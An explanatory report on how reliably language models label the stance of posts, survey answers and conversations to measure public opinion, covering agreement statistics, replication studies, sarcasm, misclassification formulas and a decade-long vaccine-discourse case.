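# How reliably language models measure changes in public opinion

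## What a language model measures when it reads opinion

Public opinion research studies what a population thinks about people, policies and events, and how those views change. For most of its history it has relied on surveys, in which researchers ask a sample of people the same questions and count the answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made another method cheap. A model can read a text written in someone's own words and, following written instructions, label it "for", "against" or "neutral", for example. Researchers and government offices now label thousands of posts, survey answers and conversations this way, and treat the counts as a measure of opinion. The counts can also be used to score persuasion. Someone testing messages can compare the labels from before and after people saw each one, and can train a system to make the difference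 larger.

The model labels a text's *stance*, the position it expresses toward a named target. People who cite the counts usually want to know about *attitudes*, meaning what people think of the target whether or not they ever write it down. Inferring attitudes from stance takes several steps, and each requires a choice that can change the final number.

### One post, from collection to trend

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely shared Twitter post read roughly "Staying at home with kids is more stressful than going to work" and attributed the claim to a new study. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, use it as an example of a text that shows weariness with lockdowns but leaves unclear what its author thinks of them as a health policy. Suppose a researcher uses a language model to read such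 posts and find out whether support for lockdowns was falling. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, carried out every step of a similar project on data center construction, so their choices can be compared with the imagined researcher's.

The researcher first collects posts, normally by searching for keywords. This post contains "staying at home", so a search would probably find it. It would miss a parent's complaint about teaching fractions at the kitchen table, even though the same policy prompted it. Koyama and colleagues searched the discussion site Reddit for phrases such as "data center" and "server farms", and found 1,257 posts. They then dropped posts about gaming, short posts that drew little response, and posts with no comments, which left 798.

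The researcher then names a target, such as "lockdowns". Joseph and colleagues needed four survey questions to cover that target: staying home, closing businesses, cancelling large events and limiting restaurants to takeout. Someone can favor two of these policies and oppose the other two. The post about parents addresses at most the first.

A *codebook* is the set of rules for which label a text should get, and a *prompt* is the written instruction that gives those rules to the model. Two people with engineering backgrounds wrote the codebook for the data center posts. Under their rules, a post that raises concerns about water, cost or health counts as against, while a post that only reports statistics has no stance. If those two rules were applied to lockdowns, they would conflict on the post about parents, which raises a concern about people's wellbeing by reporting a research finding.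 Unless someone decides which rule takes precedence, the label will depend on how the model handles the conflict, which may differ from one post to the next.

The model then returns a one-word label. Koyama and colleagues had their model reason through six steps and add a sentence or two of explanation, but only the label is counted. The post about parents gets the same label as a post demanding an end to all lockdowns tomorrow.

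The researcher computes a share of support from the labels, and the result depends on which posts are counted in the denominator. DeepSeek v3.1, the model Koyama and colleagues settled on, labeled 96 posts as in favor of data centers, 246 as against and 456 as having no stance. Support is 12% of all posts, or 28% of the posts that take a side.

Finally, the researcher compares two dates. Suppose that in March, 60 of every 1,000 lockdown posts were complaints about having children at home, and that by May, after more weeks without school, 160 were. If the model labels all these complaints as against lockdown, and the extra hundred came from people who would otherwise have posted something neutral or supportive, measured opposition rises by ten percentage points even though nobody changed their mind. A change in the reported number without a change in opinion is called a *measurement artifact*.

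The data center trend is open to a similar doubt. Koyama and colleagues found that the gap between opposing and favorable posts widened over 86 weeks, but they measured it in posts per week, and discussion of data centers on Reddit surged from 2025. Even if the ratio of opposing to favorable posts stays the same, the gap widens as the total number of posts grows. The study's codebook also labels news that a community has rejected a data center as "against," so more rejections in a week raise measured opposition even if posters are only sharing the news. Opposition may well have grown, but the counts alone don't establish it.

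### Stance, sentiment and attitude

*Sentiment* is the emotional tone of a text, positive or negative. Older software measured it by adding up scores for individual words, and researchers often treated the result as a measure of opinion. But a text's tone can easily differ from the opinion it expresses. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but opposes Trump. Similarly, a parent who writes that she cried when the school closed, but that closing it was right, is sad and supports the policy. A text can also suggest an opinion about someone it doesn't mention. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example "Romney will be a terrible president", which is negative but probably comes from someone who favors Barack Obama.

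Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) tested how much the difference between sentiment and stance matters for language models in *Stay Tuned*. They asked two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Omni, for either the sentiment of a tweet or its stance toward a named candidate, Biden or Trump, and compared the answers with scores that two people had given by hand. Answers about sentiment matched the human scores less closely, especially on tweets that mentioned both men, where an attack on one may be support for the other. On those tweets, VADER, a word-scoring tool, had a correlation of −0.1 with the human scores for Biden, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Naming the target in the prompt therefore removes much of the confusion between sentiment and stance.

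No prompt can do the same for attitude, because the missing information is not in the text. Joseph and colleagues measured this gap by comparing the posts of 1,129 Twitter users with survey answers from the same people. Human coders did the labeling, so the mismatches are ones that a model would inherit even if it read exactly as a careful person does. Leaving neutral survey answers aside, about 30% of the users whose posts looked pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given an anti-mask or anti-vaccine answer in the survey. (The researchers had deliberately drawn similar numbers from each survey stance. In the general public, where opponents were fewer, the figure would be lower.)

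Some of these people had changed their minds between the survey and the post, for instance by getting a vaccine they had once resisted. But this cannot explain all the mismatches, because two survey answers from one person matched more often than a survey answer and a post did, however long or short the time between them. The mismatches also leaned toward positions more common among liberals, and the researchers suspect that the norms of a left-leaning platform affected what people were willing to post.

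Their finding about neutral people may be the most serious problem for anyone tracking change. Coders almost never confidently identified a post as neutral, and they identified almost none of the users who had been neutral in the survey. People seem to post once they have made up their minds. Someone who moves from opposition through doubt to support would then post, if at all, only while opposed or supportive, and the period of doubt would not be recorded.

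### Posts, survey answers and conversations

How much the stance in a text differs from the writer's attitude depends partly on where the text comes from. Posts like those in the data center study are plentiful and go back years, but people choose whether and when to write them. Only 52% of the 15,160 Twitter accounts that Joseph and colleagues gathered from survey respondents had ever posted anything.

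Open-ended survey answers, which respondents write in their own words, avoid some of this because a researcher chooses whom to ask and when. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) describes a recent case in which the European Students' Union surveyed 2,800 PhD students across Europe for a policy document and used a language model to sort the answers to six open questions into themes. A newer problem with survey answers is that the respondent may not have written them. For Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, researchers had GPT-4o sort answers from a November 2024 survey into categories, including one for answers that a chatbot had probably produced.

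The third source is conversation with a chatbot. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in one week, asking about their hopes before their concerns. The company rated each transcript's sentiment toward AI from 1 to 7 and counted 5 or above as positive, which gave 67%. Anthropic first wrote that 67% of people view AI positively. A day after publication, it changed this to 67% of interviewees "expressed net positive sentiment", which is a claim about what the transcripts contain. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) looks for movement within a conversation. It used GPT-4.1 to label whether a person's successive messages in a debate with a chatbot moved toward a proposition, away from it or neither, and separately asked participants to rate their own agreement before and after.

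### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A model mislabels some texts even when researchers have chosen the right ones and defined the target clearly. To estimate how many, they compare the model's labels with *reference labels*, which human coders assign to a sample of the same texts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 posts.

| | Model: support | Model: not support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
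| **Reference: support** | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| **Reference: not support** | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| **Total** | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of supporting posts that the model labels as supporting, here 320 of 400, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of opposed or neutral posts that it labels as not supporting, here 540 of 600, or 90%. The model is wrong about 140 posts, but its estimate of support is 38%, close to the true figure of 40%.

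The estimate is close because most of the mistakes cancel. The 60 posts wrongly counted as support offset 60 of the 80 supportive posts that the model missed. Errors that fall in both directions equally often are *random error*, and in a large collection they barely change the overall share. The other 20 missed posts are *systematic error*, which falls in one direction and does not shrink with more data. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, chance typically moves the measured share by about 1.5 points. With 100,000 posts, that shrinks to about 0.15 points, but the systematic error still makes the estimate two points too low. Comparing two dates would cancel the systematic error only if it were the same on both, and its size depends on the true level of support as well as on the model.

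Reading a model's mistakes can often reveal the cause of a systematic error. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Langer Research tested Claude Opus 4 on answers to a question about what was going well in local public schools. Some respondents complained instead. Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that the model coded "I think Texas public schools are declining" as a positive attitude to public education. One plausible reason is that the question's positive wording led the model to treat the answer as positive. If so, such errors turn criticism into praise and rarely the reverse, and a survey ten times the size would contain ten times as many of them. Langer Research found at least one mismatched code in 71% of answers, on a hard task with 45 categories, but did not count how many mismatches were reversals like this one, so the size of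 the bias toward praise is unknown.

### Agreement beyond chance

All of this assumes that the reference labels are correct, but human coders also disagree with each other. Researchers can have two people label the same texts and count how often they agree, but that percentage can greatly overstate the coders' reliability when one label is much more common than the other.

Take two coders who each label 90% of texts "support" and who agree on 86% of them. If each had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "support" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both "not support" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a chance agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa, the most common *agreement coefficient*, measures how much of the remaining room the coders filled:

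kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The score is low here because the coders mostly disagree about which texts are not supportive. In 100 such texts, they agree on 83 that support the target. Each coder labels 10 texts as not supportive and would report 90% support, but only 3 of those 10 are the same texts. In the table of 1,000 posts above, the model and the reference labels also agree on 86%, but there the labels are more evenly split, so chance agreement is only 52% and kappa is 0.71.

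Koyama and colleagues describe their model as reaching 83% of the human ceiling. This figure is the model's average kappa with each of two human reviewers (0.656) divided by the kappa between the reviewers themselves (0.786). Kappa is not a percentage of correct labels, so the figure does not mean that the model labeled 83% of posts correctly.

In its basic form, kappa requires exactly two coders who have both labeled every text, and it treats all disagreements as equal. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders, even if some of them skipped texts, and lets researchers count a disagreement between "for" and "against" as bigger than one between "for" and "neutral". Two reviewers at Pew Research Center reached an alpha of 0.85, which researchers generally consider high, when they judged whether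 each of 300 survey answers was a genuine response.

Posts about lockdowns were much harder to label. Joseph and colleagues had their coders record how confident they were in each label. Where at least one coder was very confident, alpha was 0.7 or higher. Neither coder was very confident on 61% of the lockdown posts, and alpha for those posts fell to 0.40. When a model disagrees with the reference label on such a post, we can't be very confident that the model is wrong.

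## How closely models agree with human coders

When a model and a human coder label a post differently, either may be wrong, or the post may support both labels. Reported results range from models outperforming experts to models barely agreeing with the labels used in published studies. Differences in model quality explain only part of this range. Much of the rest depends on who the human coders were, what instructions they had, and how clearly the texts express an opinion.

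### Early results

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers at Annotating Political Social Media Messages*, avoided the uncertainty by choosing a question with a known answer: which party does the politician who wrote a given Twitter message belong to? Working from a single message, GPT-4 answered more accurately than experts, crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online) and *supervised classifiers*, which are models that researchers train on human-labeled examples of one task. This held in all 11 countries, and on American messages GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time. Törnberg also found that it could handle messages that relied on unspoken references, where the supervised classifiers failed. However, a message's topic or vocabulary can reveal its author's party even when the message takes no position, so a good score on this task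 doesn't show that a model can apply a codebook.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested GPT-4 more broadly, on 27 yes-or-no labeling tasks from 11 datasets. They suspected that models score well on public test sets partly because they may have seen the texts and labels in training, so they chose datasets that outsiders could not freely download. They adjusted each prompt using 250 texts and scored GPT-4 on another 1,000. Its median accuracy was 85%, but in the median task only 24.5% of texts belonged to the category, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 75% of the time.

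Recall and precision are more informative. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of the texts belonging in a category that the model finds. *Precision* is the share of the texts the model puts in a category that belong there. On nine of the 27 tasks, GPT-4 scored below 0.5 on at least one of these measures, which means that it missed more than half of the texts it should have found, that more than half of the texts it picked were wrong, or both. It did well on tasks close to summarizing but often did badly on tasks that needed cultural knowledge, such as telling national from racial and religious identities.

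Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the tasks, which means that GPT-4 usually put too many texts in the category. The number of texts a model puts in a category equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision. At the median recall (0.83) and the median precision (0.65), a category that truly covers 24.5% of texts would appear to cover 31%. If the category were support for a policy, the model would overstate support by nearly seven points.

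### Two replications of published studies

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and two groups of political scientists have since run much larger comparisons. In *Data Annotation with Large Language Models*, Yang (2025) and coauthors Wang, Zhou and Xu had 15 models relabel the texts behind 14 published political science papers, then reran the papers' analyses with the new labels. According to Yang's summary, the models agreed poorly with the original labels and only moderately with each other, and the new labels often changed the papers' conclusions.

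Unofficial reading notes on the paper, titled *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 to 0.41 between models and the original labels, and of 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. Content analysts usually ask for 0.8. A companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, defines the 37% as the share of cases in which an estimate changed sign or gained or lost statistical significance. These figures are secondhand and may contain mistakes. The 37% also counts an effect that shrinks until it just misses significance the same as one that reverses.

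However, the choice of model can reverse a study's conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeated a study of whether economic news gives Russian officials credit for good developments and spares them blame for bad ones. In the original study, crowd workers' labels of news fragments showed that good news was about 24 percentage points more likely to be attributed to officials. When the analysis was repeated with labels from eight models, different models led to opposing conclusions.

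Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used a similar design but reached a much more favorable conclusion. They also took 14 political science studies, though not exactly the same ones. From each study they drew 100 texts and asked one yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. Thirteen models and the three researchers, who are PhD students in politics and government, answered using the same codebook, and the researchers worked separately. The table shows the average alphas, with the studies split by how well the three researchers agreed with each other.

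| | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| **Seven studies with human alpha above 0.4** | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| **Seven studies with human alpha below 0.4** | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The other twelve models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same studies. The hardest question was whether a parliamentary speech used emotive rhetoric. Pairs of human coders agreed on 53% of speeches, and alpha was slightly below zero.

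Models also disagreed with each other more often on the texts that divided the human coders. Where all three coders had given the same label, two models picked at random differed about 8% of the time. Where the coders had split two to one, two models differed about 25% of the time, and the models sided with the majority of coders in about two-thirds of cases. So the models detected something in these texts that most of the coders also saw, but far from reliably.

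To test whether the three students found the texts hard because they weren't specialists, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with doctorates and relevant expertise to label 20 texts from one of two studies. The models had agreed most on half of these texts and least on the other half. The experts also had trouble with the texts that divided the models, agreeing with each other 60% of the time, compared with 93% on the other texts and the 50% expected from coin flips.

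The 165 crowd workers did much worse than either the students or the models. On the easy texts from these two studies, models matched the students' labels 96% of the time and crowd workers matched them 66% of the time. Some of the early praise for language models was for outperforming crowd workers, which may be an easy standard to meet.

### How both replications can be right

Yang and colleagues compared their models with the original labels, which came from people in some papers and from supervised classifiers in others. When a language model disagrees with a classifier's label, the classifier may well be wrong, and the mismatch doesn't directly show how people read the text. Nakamura and colleagues compared their models with new labels from people who used the same written rules as the models.

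Those rules matter because coders often know more than their codebook contains. They discuss difficult examples and agree on how to interpret them, but may never write that down. Yang and colleagues also had people label texts to check their results, and those coders first resolved their disagreements on 20 shared texts. This probably made the coders more consistent, but it gave them information the models did not have. Nakamura and colleagues prohibited such discussions to keep the comparison fair.

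To keep the comparison even, the students had no training for the individual tasks, no practice round and no chance to settle differences, all of which content analysts recommend. Trained coders can agree far more closely on a suitable task, as Pew Research Center's two reviewers did with an alpha of 0.85. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their human benchmark is probably lower than a trained team would reach. They found that models can match careful people who have only a codebook to go on, but with 100 texts per study, the models could still be moderately better or worse than those people. When a category is rare, changing one label can also move alpha a good deal.

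Still, the low alphas in the less favorable replication don't necessarily mean that the models coded the texts poorly. Nakamura and colleagues also tested models on three studies that had published detailed codebooks and original human labels. In one of them, the six original coders agreed with each other at an average of only 0.45, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with those coders at about 0.44. Judged only against the customary 0.8, the models would seem to have failed, even though they agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

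The use of newer models explains less of the difference in agreement. Nakamura and colleagues included models from 2026, but two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, also scored within the ranges in the table.

A model can agree with people as well as people agree with each other and still alter a study's conclusions. In an invented example, one person labels 50 of 100 posts as supportive. A second person disagrees about ten posts, five in each direction, and so also finds 50% support. A model disagrees with the first person about ten posts too, but it labels all ten as supportive and so finds 60% support. Cohen's kappa with the first person is 0.80 in both cases. Kappa depends mainly on how often coders disagree, but the estimate of public support depends almost entirely on the direction of their disagreements.

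A different team of human coders might also have overturned some of the published findings, because coders with an alpha of 0.28 disagree enough to change many estimates.

### What a clearer codebook changes

If vague rules cause much of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of their harder tasks, deciding whether a document from a Cold War crisis discussed the adversary's domestic politics. They wrote tighter definitions, listed what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. The same three people and 13 models then relabeled the same texts. Agreement among the people rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several recent models and the people reached 0.54 to 0.64.

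The people had written the new rules and had already seen the texts, so familiarity may account for some of the gain. But most recent models also came to agree with them more, which suggests that the written rules account for much of it. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. These results also come from only one task. Baranski and coauthors report something similar from experimental economics. Models sometimes agreed poorly with research assistants or failed to reproduce a published result, and better prompts reduced both problems.

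In a study of opinion, a low alpha is often worth investigating before blaming the model, because the coders may be resolving a conflict between two rules differently. This could happen with the rules for data center posts.

### Explicit and implicit stance

Most of the texts in these replications did not express personal opinions, and the questions were often about topic or style. Coding stance has its own difficulties. Writers state an *explicit* stance outright, as in "keep the citizenship question off the census", but readers must infer an *implicit* one. For example, someone who writes that her grandmother is now afraid to answer the door to a census worker probably opposes the question, but hasn't said so.

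People in a discussion often imply their views rather than state them. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied online meetings in which small groups of Americans debated proposals on political reform, climate and the economy. They had GPT-4o label thousands of statements as opposed, neutral or supportive toward the proposal under discussion. To check the labels, four graduate students labeled 40 of the statements. The students' alpha was 0.558, and all four chose the same label for only 37.5% of the statements.

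The researchers then compared each student, and the model, with the consensus of the other three students. GPT-4o was at least as close to the consensus as the student in 150 of 160 comparisons, or 94%. That figure includes ties, which occur easily with only three labels, so it doesn't show that the model was usually closer than the student.

Tweets about presidential candidates seem to be easier. In a study by Griswold and colleagues, two people's scores for such tweets had an intraclass correlation of 0.85. This coefficient measures agreement on numerical scores, so it isn't directly comparable with an alpha for categories. GPT-4 Omni's scores, without extra training, had a correlation of 0.78 with the average human score. Puschmann and Meyer (2026) compared five classification models on news articles, checking them against 36,320 human coding decisions. Language models outperformed the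 simpler models on stance toward climate policies and movements, but the simpler models were good enough for easier tasks, such as finding political content.

Li and Conrad (2024) made the most direct attempt to test the role of explicit wording, in *Advancing Annotation of Stance in Social Media Posts*. They collected tweets about adding a citizenship question to the 2020 US census, a proposal the Supreme Court had blocked. Ten crowd workers rated each tweet twice, once for whether its author favored the question and once for whether the author seemed to think the census would include it. The second judgment takes more inference, because people often say whether they favor something but rarely say what they believe a form will contain.

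GPT-4 was much better at identifying opinions about the question than at identifying authors who didn't know the court had blocked it. Li and Conrad measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. With two labeled examples in the prompt, GPT-4's F1 was 0.86 for tweets that favored the question, 0.61 for tweets that opposed it, and 0.35 for authors who didn't know it had been blocked. Without the examples, GPT-4 correctly identified none of those authors, so its F1 for them was zero. GPT-4 is an old model, but according to the reading notes on Yang's paper, newer models also agree closely with human coders where the evidence is explicit and much less where coders must infer.

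Li and Conrad argue that models match people best on explicit texts. They didn't measure explicitness separately, so they inferred it from how much the ten ratings of each tweet varied. This is reasonable but somewhat circular, because ratings can also vary when workers are careless, and the average of widely varying ratings is a less reliable reference label. A model that read every tweet perfectly would still disagree with the labels more often on those tweets. A better test would have one group of people rate how explicitly each post states its position and another group label the position.

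Models can sometimes interpret implicit meaning. The politicians in Törnberg's study often hinted at their meaning, but GPT-4 usually identified their parties. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, by Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, compared models' and hired coders' labels for Spanish news articles with experts' labels. The models came closer to the experts, particularly where the task needed context, such as spotting subtle political criticism. Models seem to have trouble when a text is implicit and the question also lacks a settled answer. There may be no right answer, for example, to whether a frightened grandmother in a post makes it "against", whereas a politician belongs to a party whatever the message says.

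A model that labels hinted opinions "neutral" can bias a measurement of public opinion even when its overall agreement with human coders is good. If one side of a debate hints at its views while the other states them plainly, the model will undercount the side that hints. Li and Conrad point to evidence that Trump supporters understated their support in 2016 because they expected disapproval.

### Sarcasm and small models

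Sarcasm is an especially damaging kind of implicit stance because the literal words express the opposite of the writer's view. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a test that includes many sarcastic posts. Its first version has 1,000 short posts about academic research, which models must sort into praise, critique, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. Of the 59 models Haman tested, the best low-cost ones agreed with the reference labels on about 97% to 99% of posts, and several good ones could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars.

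Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, agreed with the reference labels on 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts. If 5% of the posts about a policy were sarcastic attacks worded as praise, a model that recognized 4% of them and took the rest literally would add almost five percentage points of false support. According to the reading notes on Yang's paper, models also became more reliable above about 12 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Together with Mistral 7B's poor results, this is fairly good evidence against using the smallest models, although researchers with confidential survey answers may be tempted to use them because they can run on the researchers' own machines.

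The high scores at the other end are harder to interpret. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post entered the test only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. Haman then checked the labels by hand. This procedure removes most borderline posts and favors those that models find easy to classify. Real sarcasm is often less clear, and Haman cites earlier work in which both people and models labeled it unreliably. ContentBench therefore shows that cheap models can now recognize clear sarcasm, far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it provides little evidence of how well they would handle a real dispute full of private jokes.

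### Whether human labels are still the standard

Haman used models to supply the correct answers, which would have seemed odd a few years ago. Researchers normally took the human label as correct and counted every mismatch as the model's error. Some researchers now reject that rule. Bisbee and Spirling titled a 2026 working paper *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, and Nakamura and colleagues argue that you can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the model was wrong, the person was wrong or the text was ambiguous.

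There is decent evidence that models can label text more accurately than human coders. GPT-4 was more accurate than experts when the true answer was known, and models matched expert labels of Spanish news more closely than hired coders did. In one of the three studies with detailed codebooks, on political violence in Pakistan, agreement with the original labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. It was only 0.46 for the three students using the same codebook, so giving a student's label priority over a model's would have made those data worse.

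Pangakis and Wolken defend human labels on different grounds. A category such as "supports the lockdown" means whatever the researchers decide it means, so they need human judgments to check whether a model applies it as they intended. This argument holds even if people are no more accurate than models, but it requires the human coders to know what the researchers intended, which crowd workers often don't.

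In practice, the two camps disagree less than it seems. Nakamura and colleagues reject treating the human label as correct in every disagreement, but they still want researchers to code a small random sample by hand, drop models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, and review the texts on which models differ. For texts that stay ambiguous, they would report a range of possible results.

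A more important limit of their evidence for measuring opinion is that coders can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. If two people and a model all followed the data center codebook and labeled news of a rejected project "against", alpha would be 1, even though such news need not express anyone's opinion. Nakamura and colleagues similarly point out that coding every unclear text as "no" would raise agreement but make the measure less valid.

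Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. In a study of harmful online content, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average alpha of 0.70 among models and 0.62 among people. The models may have agreed more because they read more carefully, or because they learned from much the same text and make the same mistakes. Haman describes a 2026 study by Goodall and colleagues in which models labeled ethnographic texts poorly even for features on which human coders agreed strongly. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful sign that a text is difficult, but they may also agree on difficult texts.

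A model can give the right labels without following the codebook. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by renaming labels, reordering the codebook and changing which definition went with which label. Clearer codebooks had improved the models' accuracy, but models that gave valid labels and could recover the definitions still failed some of these tests. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "support" will match human coders on most posts. It will mislabel posts where the researchers' definition differs from everyday use, and a small validation sample may contain few of them.

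Comparing a model's labels with evidence other than human coding is a better test of validity, as Törnberg did with party membership. Benoit and colleagues (2025) proposed using language models in place of experts to interpret political texts. When they applied the method to the policy declarations of coalition governments, the results fit standard theories of how governments form better than hand-coded estimates did. For opinion, a survey can provide the comparison. Goyal and colleagues had participants rate the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the meetings. When a group's statements averaged one step more supportive on the model's three-step scale, the group's ratings moved about 1.6 points further toward the proposal. Even participants who had said nothing on the topic moved about 1.2 points further. The labels evidently reflected something real about the discussions. But each group's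 score averaged many statements, so the labels could be wrong about many individual speakers without weakening the result much.

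## How labels become an estimate of change in a population

When a model counts the texts that support a policy, its total has two parts: supporting texts that it labeled correctly, and opposed or neutral texts that it mistook for support. If *p* is the true share of supporting texts, the first part is sensitivity times *p*. The second is the model's error rate on the other texts, which is 1 minus specificity, times their share. So:

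measured share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose sensitivity is 0.85, specificity is 0.90, and 40% of texts support the policy. The model correctly labels 0.85 × 40% = 34% of all texts as support and wrongly labels another 0.10 × 60% = 6% as support, for a total of 40%. The false positives exactly offset the supportive texts it missed, so a researcher who compared only the totals with human labels would not notice the errors.

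Now let the true share change from p₁ to p₂ while both error rates stay the same. Subtracting one measured share from the other gives:

measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (p₂ − p₁)

Here the multiplier is 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75, so a true rise from 40% to 44% appears as a rise from 40% to 43%. The multiplier is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that labels at random. As long as its error rates hold steady, an imperfect model that does better than chance gets the direction of a change right but understates its size. This is a fair reason to accept mediocre labels when only the direction matters.

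But error rates can change, for example because people use new expressions or because the company behind the model updates it. Suppose opinion stays at 40% and specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The model now wrongly adds 0.15 × 60% = 9%, and again reports 43%. For 1,000 texts at each date:

| | True support | Correctly labeled support | Wrongly labeled support | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
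| **First date** | 400 | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| **Second date, opinion has moved** | 440 | 374 | 56 | 430 |
| **Second date, specificity has fallen** | 400 | 340 | 90 | 430 |

In both of the last two rows, the model labeled 430 texts as support and 570 otherwise, so the labels alone can't be used to tell the rows apart. Someone has to check texts from the second date as well as the first.

The problem is worse for rare opinions. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the example of software that correctly identifies 98% of rooftops with solar panels and 97% of those without. If 2% of roofs have panels, the software reports 4.9%. If that share doubles to 4%, it reports 6.8%, so the share seems to have grown by less than 40%. If the true share stays at 2% but the software's accuracy on roofs without panels falls from 97% to 95%, it reports 6.9%, almost the same as after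 the doubling. A researcher tracking a view that few people hold faces the same errors, even with a model that is right 97% of the time.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They have been inverting the formula to recover the true share since at least 1970, according to *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023). Correcting a trend this way requires the error rates at both dates.

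### A decade of posts about vaccines

To measure a trend of this kind, Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025), in *The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse*, collected 18.7 million English-language posts about vaccines from Twitter (now X) from 2013 to 2022. They sampled 2,000 posts from each month and had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, label each one as in favor of vaccines, against them or neither. The shares for and against both rose slowly until 2020. The share in favor then fell, recovered and fell again. The share against dipped in late 2020, rose steeply from 2021 and overtook the share in favor by late 2022.

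The researchers also labeled 500 posts by hand, and the model matched their labels 66% of the time. They argue that the labels can show which way opinion in the posts was moving, though not the exact proportions, because random guessing would match only 33%. The formula partly supports this. With their reported error rates, it gives a multiplier of about 0.63 for opposition, so a true rise of ten points would appear as a rise of about six. But this assumes that the error rates stayed the same for ten years, and Gyawali and colleagues report only one set of rates for all 500 posts, which can't show whether they changed.

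The errors were also very lopsided. The model's shares below follow from its recall and precision. (They add up to slightly more than 100% because the published averages aren't quite consistent with each other.)

| | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| **In favor** | 38% | about 45% |
| **Against** | 28% | about 48% |
| **Neither** | 33% | about 9% |

The model labeled only 23% of the neutral posts correctly. It must have labeled roughly half or more of them "against", because it mislabeled too few favorable posts to account for all the incorrect "against" labels.

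This undermines the most striking result, that opposition overtook support. In the 500 checked posts, the human labels showed support ten points ahead, while the model's labels showed opposition slightly ahead. The model could therefore have shown opposition leading in late 2022 even if supporting posts were still more common. The model also labels some neutral posts as opposing, which can create a false trend. If neutral news replaced supporting posts that made up 10% of the total, measured opposition would rise by about four points or more, with no increase in opposing posts.

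The steep climb after 2021 is harder to dismiss, because labeling errors would have to change a great deal to produce it alone, but there are still reasons to doubt its size. Gyawali and colleagues noticed that the model made mistakes on posts with aggressive or negative wording. One person complained that the age for vaccine eligibility kept going up and ended with "KNOCK IT OFF". The human label was "in favor", presumably because the writer wanted the vaccine, but the model chose "against". People mostly write such complaints while a vaccine is being rolled out. The researchers also counted negative words and found a rapid increase from late 2021. More opposition would produce more negative words, but so would more anger of any kind, which could also cause more labeling errors. The word counts therefore don't independently confirm the climb.

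The subject of the posts also changed. More than 75% of the posts from the COVID-19 years were about COVID-19 vaccines. Someone who had always trusted the measles vaccine and distrusted the COVID-19 vaccine from the start might have moved from the "in favor" count to the "against" count without changing their mind about either. Gyawali and colleagues attribute the drop in favorable posts in 2020 largely to a change of topic, as people wrote about the lack of a vaccine and the difficulty of developing one.

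The study gives decent evidence that opposing posts became more common after 2021, but weak evidence about how much more common they became or whether they outnumbered supporting ones. The slow rise before 2020 is so small that a slight change in the errors could explain it.

### Who posts, and how often

Gyawali and colleagues warn that their results describe posts and should not be used alone to draw conclusions about the general population. They kept at most one post per account per day, which limited the influence of very active accounts. But an account that posted every day could still count thirty times as much in a month as one that posted once.

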